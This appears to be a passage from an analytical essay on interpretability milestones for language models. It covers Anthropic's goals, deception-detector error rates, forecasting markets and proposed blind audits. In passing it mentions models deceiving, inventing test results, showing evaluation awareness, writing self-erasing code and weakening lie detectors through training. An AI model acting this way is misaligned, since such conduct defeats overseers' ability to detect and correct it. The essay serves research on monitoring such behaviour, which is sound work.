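It is also harder to tell what a language model has learned that people don't know. AlphaZero was trained without human games, and the chess researchers could compare its games with human ones. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so an idea that looks new may come from a text the researchers haven't read.

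## Which milestones would show real progress?

Anthropic and several forecasters have set targets for interpretability in language models, but most of these targets have no test as clear as one on new chess puzzles or new patients. Without such a test, people could still be arguing at the end of 2028 about whether the field has met them.

### Anthropic's two goals

The best-known target comes from Amodei's April 2025 essay, where he wrote that Anthropic had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That could mean the start or the end of the year. He gave no measure of success, and it is hard to say when a tool has found most of a model's problems because nobody has a complete list of them.

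If the deadline is the start of 2027, Anthropic will almost certainly miss it. Its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview found faults but didn't measure what share of all the faults its tools had caught. In AuditBench, agents with internal tools found the planted behaviour less than half the time, even in the easiest group of models. A deadline at the end of 2027 would give the company another year, but it would still need to decide what to count.

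A developer could track the problems that users and outside researchers find in the year after a release. It could then count how many of these its internal tools had flagged beforehand. This would leave out any fault that nobody notices, but it would give "most" a measurable meaning.

Anthropic's other goal, set in February 2026, included using interpretability by 1 October 2026 in a way that gave "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", according to *Previous goals* (2026), the company's archive of its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in this part of the goal, and warned that examining a new model's internals might take longer than the time available before release. The roadmap accompanies the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. Its goals are not binding, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, and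 version 3.0 of the policy also dropped a commitment to pause development if safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. The update reports that interpretability has become an important part of the company's assessments and features in all recent system cards. This shows that Anthropic uses the evidence, but the update doesn't address whether the evidence adds anything to behavioural tests, which was the goal. The self-erasing code in the Mythos Preview card suggests that it sometimes does. The roadmap Anthropic (2026) published the same day has no dated goal for interpretability, though the company promises to explain more of its thinking about alignment goals.

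Another goal from the same roadmap is a better target because it is clear what would have counted as failure. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways past the filters that stop Claude from helping with weapons, and it wanted an in-house method that could match all of them together. It said in advance that it would compare the two sets of findings. It then tested its automated system on the same 8 questions and 3 generations of filter that the outsiders had faced. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 contests and tied in the other, though Anthropic judged the results itself. The company could run the same kind of contest between auditors with and without internal tools.

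### What "reliably" would demand

Suppose that one session in 1,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of harmful sessions while raising a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 sessions, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so the share of its alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9%. If only one session in 100,000 is harmful, the share falls to about 0.1%.

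How much this matters depends on what the developer does with an alarm. Checking the 1,094 flagged sessions is far easier than checking all 100,000. If a second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, about 90 real alarms and 10 false ones remain. Google DeepMind and Anthropic use their probes in roughly this way. A second check suits these probes because another model can read a request for help with a weapon and judge it.

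Deception is harder, since the text may look innocent and the detector's alarm may be the only evidence. If nobody can double-check the alarms, far fewer of them can be false. For 90% of alarms to be real in the example above, the detector could flag only about one harmless session in 10,000.

Manifold's *AI honesty #3* uses a standard of this kind. Users of the Manifold website bet play money on whether interpretability tools will detect deception by 2027. The question's creator would accept a tool that catches 30% of deceptions with almost no false alarms, but not one that catches only 1%. With one false alarm per 10,000 harmless sessions, the 30% tool would raise 30 real alarms and 10 false ones. Its alarms would be much more believable than the 95% detector's, but it would miss 70 of 100 harmful sessions. It could therefore satisfy the question's creator without coming near Amodei's goal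 of detecting most problems.

Amodei's goal is much easier than the 99.9% standard Nanda had in mind when he wrote *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Both could be right, because a tool that finds most problems can still miss the one that causes a catastrophe.

Testing such a detector takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that it flags fewer than one harmless session in 10,000, researchers would need to run it on about 30,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms. They also need deceptive sessions to measure how many it catches. If it catches 95 out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 89% to 98%. Smith and Chughtai (2025) point out that a test needs unambiguous examples of both honest and deceptive behaviour. Researchers can plant examples in bulk, but it is much harder to collect 100 natural ones that everybody agrees are deception.

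The deception team at FAR.AI, a research non-profit, argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that nobody can trust evaluations of a model without reliable deception detection. That claim is a little too strong, because Anthropic learned something useful by suppressing evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, even though the method was far from reliable.

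### Casper's list and the forecasters

In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper's test for interpretability is whether it is "useful and competitive in practical applications". A tool passes if it does a job somebody wants done, at least as well as the alternatives. Later in 2024, he described a harder test, which also requires the tool to help safety more than it helps developers build more capable models.

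The ten predictions he made about Anthropic's 2024 paper on SAEs show how to apply this. He gave an 80% to 99% chance to three results that researchers had already achieved in other papers, such as steering with hand-picked features. He gave the other seven a 5% to 25% chance, and most of them required SAEs to compete with another method. He gave 25% to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data, and 5% to doing the same for one that wasn't.

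In Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, traders bet on whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. The question's creator presumed that they hadn't, invited objections, and resolved it as "no" in June. We can't tell much from this about whether researchers had achieved four or five. OpenAI's work on the toxic persona has since come fairly close to achieving the 25% item, but ordinary training repaired that model just as well, so the work doesn't clearly pass Casper's test.

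Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI safety, created a bigger market on Manifold about whether researchers will understand any useful internal pattern in a language model by the end of 2026. To count, the pattern must be something that AI and cognitive science didn't know about in 2006. Finding where a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower isn't enough, because older programs could represent that too. The discovery has to help explain something older programs couldn't do, such as hold a realistic conversation. Nearly 800 people had traded on the question by May 2026, when the market probability was 26%. Yudkowsky decides the result himself, so traders are partly forecasting his opinion.

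| Target | Set by | Deadline | Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably detect most model problems | Amodei, April 2025 | "by 2027" | None given | Far from met on the published evidence |
| Add meaningful signal to behavioural tests | Anthropic, February 2026 | 1 October 2026 | None given | Retired in October, with no result on this point |
| Achieve 8 of Casper's 10 results | Manifold user, 2024 | 26 May 2025 | Creator's judgement | Settled as "no" |
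| Find a pattern unfamiliar in 2006 | Yudkowsky, on Manifold | End of 2026 | His own judgement | 26% in May 2026 |
| Define deception and detect it | Manifold user | By 2027 | Roughly 30% caught, with almost no false alarms | 48% in 2025 |
| Fully interpret GPT-1 | Gao, December 2025 | None | Strict tests that all methods then failed | Not yet reached when Gao wrote |

The odds deserve different amounts of weight. Only 17 people had traded on the deception question, and its 48% is more than a year old in a field that has changed a great deal since. Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* stood at 33% in April 2026, but it had only eight traders and doesn't close until 2055, so that figure isn't a reliable measure of how much has been solved.

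### Counts and demonstrations

A milestone is more informative when optimists and sceptics give it very different odds than when both expect it to happen. Casper gave a 95% chance to steering with hand-picked features. Someone certain of it would have been only about 5% more confident than he was, so the result could hardly help anyone choose between their views.

Striking demonstrations usually fail this test, because researchers can try many examples and publish the best. An explanation can also be plausible but wrong. Neuroscientists once tried their standard methods on the 6502, a simple chip that engineers understand completely. Their explanations looked reasonable but didn't show how the chip works. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment was better evidence, but it covered only one feature, which the researchers had chosen.

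Another reason the number of features is weak evidence is that researchers choose it when they set the size of an SAE's dictionary before training. Going from 30 million features to 300 million may show only that they spent more on computing. Having more features can also make the results harder to use. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other matters irrelevant to safety.

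Reconstruction scores have a similar fault. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls that his team could work on improving these scores but couldn't tell from them whether the technique was useful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argues more generally that without measurable improvement on a useful task, it isn't clear that anyone understands models better.

The share of neurons with a label depends on how strict the labeller is, as the jump from 1.7% to 70% for one old model showed, and it doesn't measure how neurons work together. A count of research problems can also mislead. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) tracked a list that Nanda had drawn up. The question resolved at 14%, up from 6% (12 problems) when it opened, but it counted every problem that somebody had worked on, whether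 or not it had been solved.

Governments could make this worse by adopting a measure too early. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* suggests that American officials could start developing standard metrics, though it calls this "potentially premature". It also recommends that federal agencies prefer more interpretable AI systems when they buy, which would require a way to rank them. If that ranking counted labelled features, companies would have a good reason to produce many labels.

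### What makes a test informative

Researchers should record their predictions, with a date and a definition of success, before they see the results, so that they can't adjust their claims afterwards. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected to a later set of Casper's predictions because they concerned each laboratory's next SAE paper, and what goes into a paper depends on how a team happens to divide up its work. He recommended predicting what would happen by a particular date.

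Casper's own contest shows why the definition matters. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes two small networks that Casper trained with hidden rules, which he challenged others to find in February 2023. One network sorted images of handwritten digits, and a team found its rule. The other sorted pairs of numbers. Entrants explained how it worked but didn't find its rule, and Casper accepted their answer with some reservations. The organizers of a contest with more at stake would have to decide beforehand whether such an answer wins.

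Judges can check a tool's answer against a rule deliberately hidden in a model, but finding a fault that arose naturally is better evidence of what the tool can do in practice. The model should also be as large as the ones companies sell, because two methods have already had problems when researchers scaled them from small networks to large ones.

The comparison also has to be fair, with the same hours, computing budget and access to the training data for the simpler method as for the new one. The time and computing used to build the interpretability tools should count toward the new method's total. Researchers can still choose tasks that suit their method. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* recommends problems where something blocks the standard methods, for instance when the only available training data contains a misleading clue. This is reasonable as long as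 the obstacle exists in real life and the researchers didn't create it to handicap the standard methods.

Finally, people with nothing to gain from the result should check it. Their checks require less trust when anyone can verify a task's answers. Martian, an AI company, has announced a $1 million interpretability prize that focuses on models that write code, partly because people can test code. The company hopes for explanations that identify causes, generalise, and help with real engineering on the largest models.

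No published result seems to meet all of these conditions, but a test that met most of them would be worth much more than another demonstration.

### Predicting a fault before anyone sees it

Correctly predicting a new model's faults from its internals would be the clearest success for the optimists. Researchers would examine the internals before behavioural testing began and give an outside group a list of the faults they expected. One entry might be that the model will invent test results in more than 5% of the programming tasks it can't finish. Testers who hadn't seen the list would then check the model for faults.

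Many faults recur from one model to the next, so a second team should write its own list using only the training data and the record of earlier models. Wrong predictions have to count too, because a long enough list will contain some right ones. If the internal team got 14 out of 20 right and the other team 4 out of 20, that result would be strong evidence that something like Amodei's brain scan is possible, and hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that the returns are close to nil.

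If the internal team did no better on several models in a row, the sceptics would have the stronger case for the near term. This would weaken the pragmatists' case less, because they mainly hope to explain faults that have already appeared.

### A blind audit with equal budgets

In most past auditing games, the auditors were told that the model had a fault. A harder version would include some sound models, and auditors would lose points for calling them faulty. One team would use only behavioural tests, while the other would also have tools for examining the models' internals.

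Companies could take natural faults from their own archives. A developer that fixed a problem during training may still have the earlier version of the model, and knows what was wrong with it. The fault would have to be one the developer never publicised, which rules out well-known cases such as the version of ChatGPT that flattered its users.

The audit would also need to be large. If one method's true success rate is 50% and another's is 65%, researchers would need roughly 170 independent attempts with each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. AI agents could make that many attempts, but a contest between two human teams on one model would give very little evidence about which method is better.

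A clear win for internal tools would support both optimists and pragmatists, so the judges should record which tools the winners relied on. Wins from probes or verbalisers would favour the pragmatists, and wins from tracing circuits would support Gao's case for deeper understanding. A draw would favour Segerie's advice to use ordinary methods, especially if the internal tools took months to build.

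### A decision that internal evidence changed

Amodei expects examinations of a model's internals to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models. So far the published record contains warnings but no clear case in which they changed a release. To produce such a case, the people responsible could use the behavioural evidence alone to decide whether to release a model, and record their decision. They would then read the internal evidence and decide again. A different second decision would show that the internal evidence had changed it, which is hard to establish in any other way.

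This meets Orgad and colleagues' requirement that an insight change what people do, but it wouldn't show that the change was right. Outsiders would have to examine the model later and judge whether the delay or restriction made sense. They would need access inside the company to see both decisions. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators and has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments can support such access.

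A justified change to a decision would be the best result for the pragmatists, because it would show that partial understanding is enough to act on. If companies ran this procedure on a dozen models through 2028 and never changed a decision, interpretability would look like an optional supplement. But that result would mean little if all the models had been sound, or if the internal analysis had been finished only after the release, as Anthropic warned it might be.

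### A repair that survives more training

Developers keep training their models, so a repair has to survive further training. In a fair test, one team would correct a naturally occurring fault using the model's internal features, and another would correct it through ordinary training with the same examples and amount of computation. The developer would then train both versions on unrelated tasks for some weeks, and outsiders would try to bring the fault back.

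They should also test whether the detector still works. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists this as an open problem. It asks how a lie detector might weaken when a model is trained against it, either deliberately, to teach honesty, or because the detector's outputs leak into the training data. It also asks how anyone could argue that a technique developed on current models will work on future ones.

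Goodfire's plan to control what models learn would look much stronger if a repair based on interpretability outlasted one made by ordinary training. If that repair used a simple direction that nobody could explain, this would also count against Gao's warning about such fixes. If the interpretability repair soon failed while the ordinary one held, the sceptics would be right that developers should start with ordinary training. If both failed, the problem would be with repairing models in general.

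### Neurons in combination

People outside Goodfire need to replicate Cammarata's audit with a test that goes beyond single neurons. They could pick neurons at random and have AI agents describe each one. A predictor that sees only the descriptions would then record its predictions of how switching off two, five or fifty of the neurons together will affect the model's answer, before researchers run the experiment.

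Predictions made from the descriptions should beat two baselines. The first is a predictor that is given the text but no descriptions, since a good language model can often predict how another model will respond. The second measures the effect of switching off each neuron by itself and adds the effects up. It would do well if neurons mostly act separately, so the researchers should include groups of neurons that interact.

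If the descriptions beat both baselines on a leading model, they would support Cammarata's hope that each explanation makes the next one easier and Gao's belief that full understanding is worth pursuing. A developer would still have to turn that understanding into something practical. If the descriptions worked for single neurons but failed for groups, Nanda's doubts about combinations would look justified, and labelling a larger share of neurons wouldn't resolve them.
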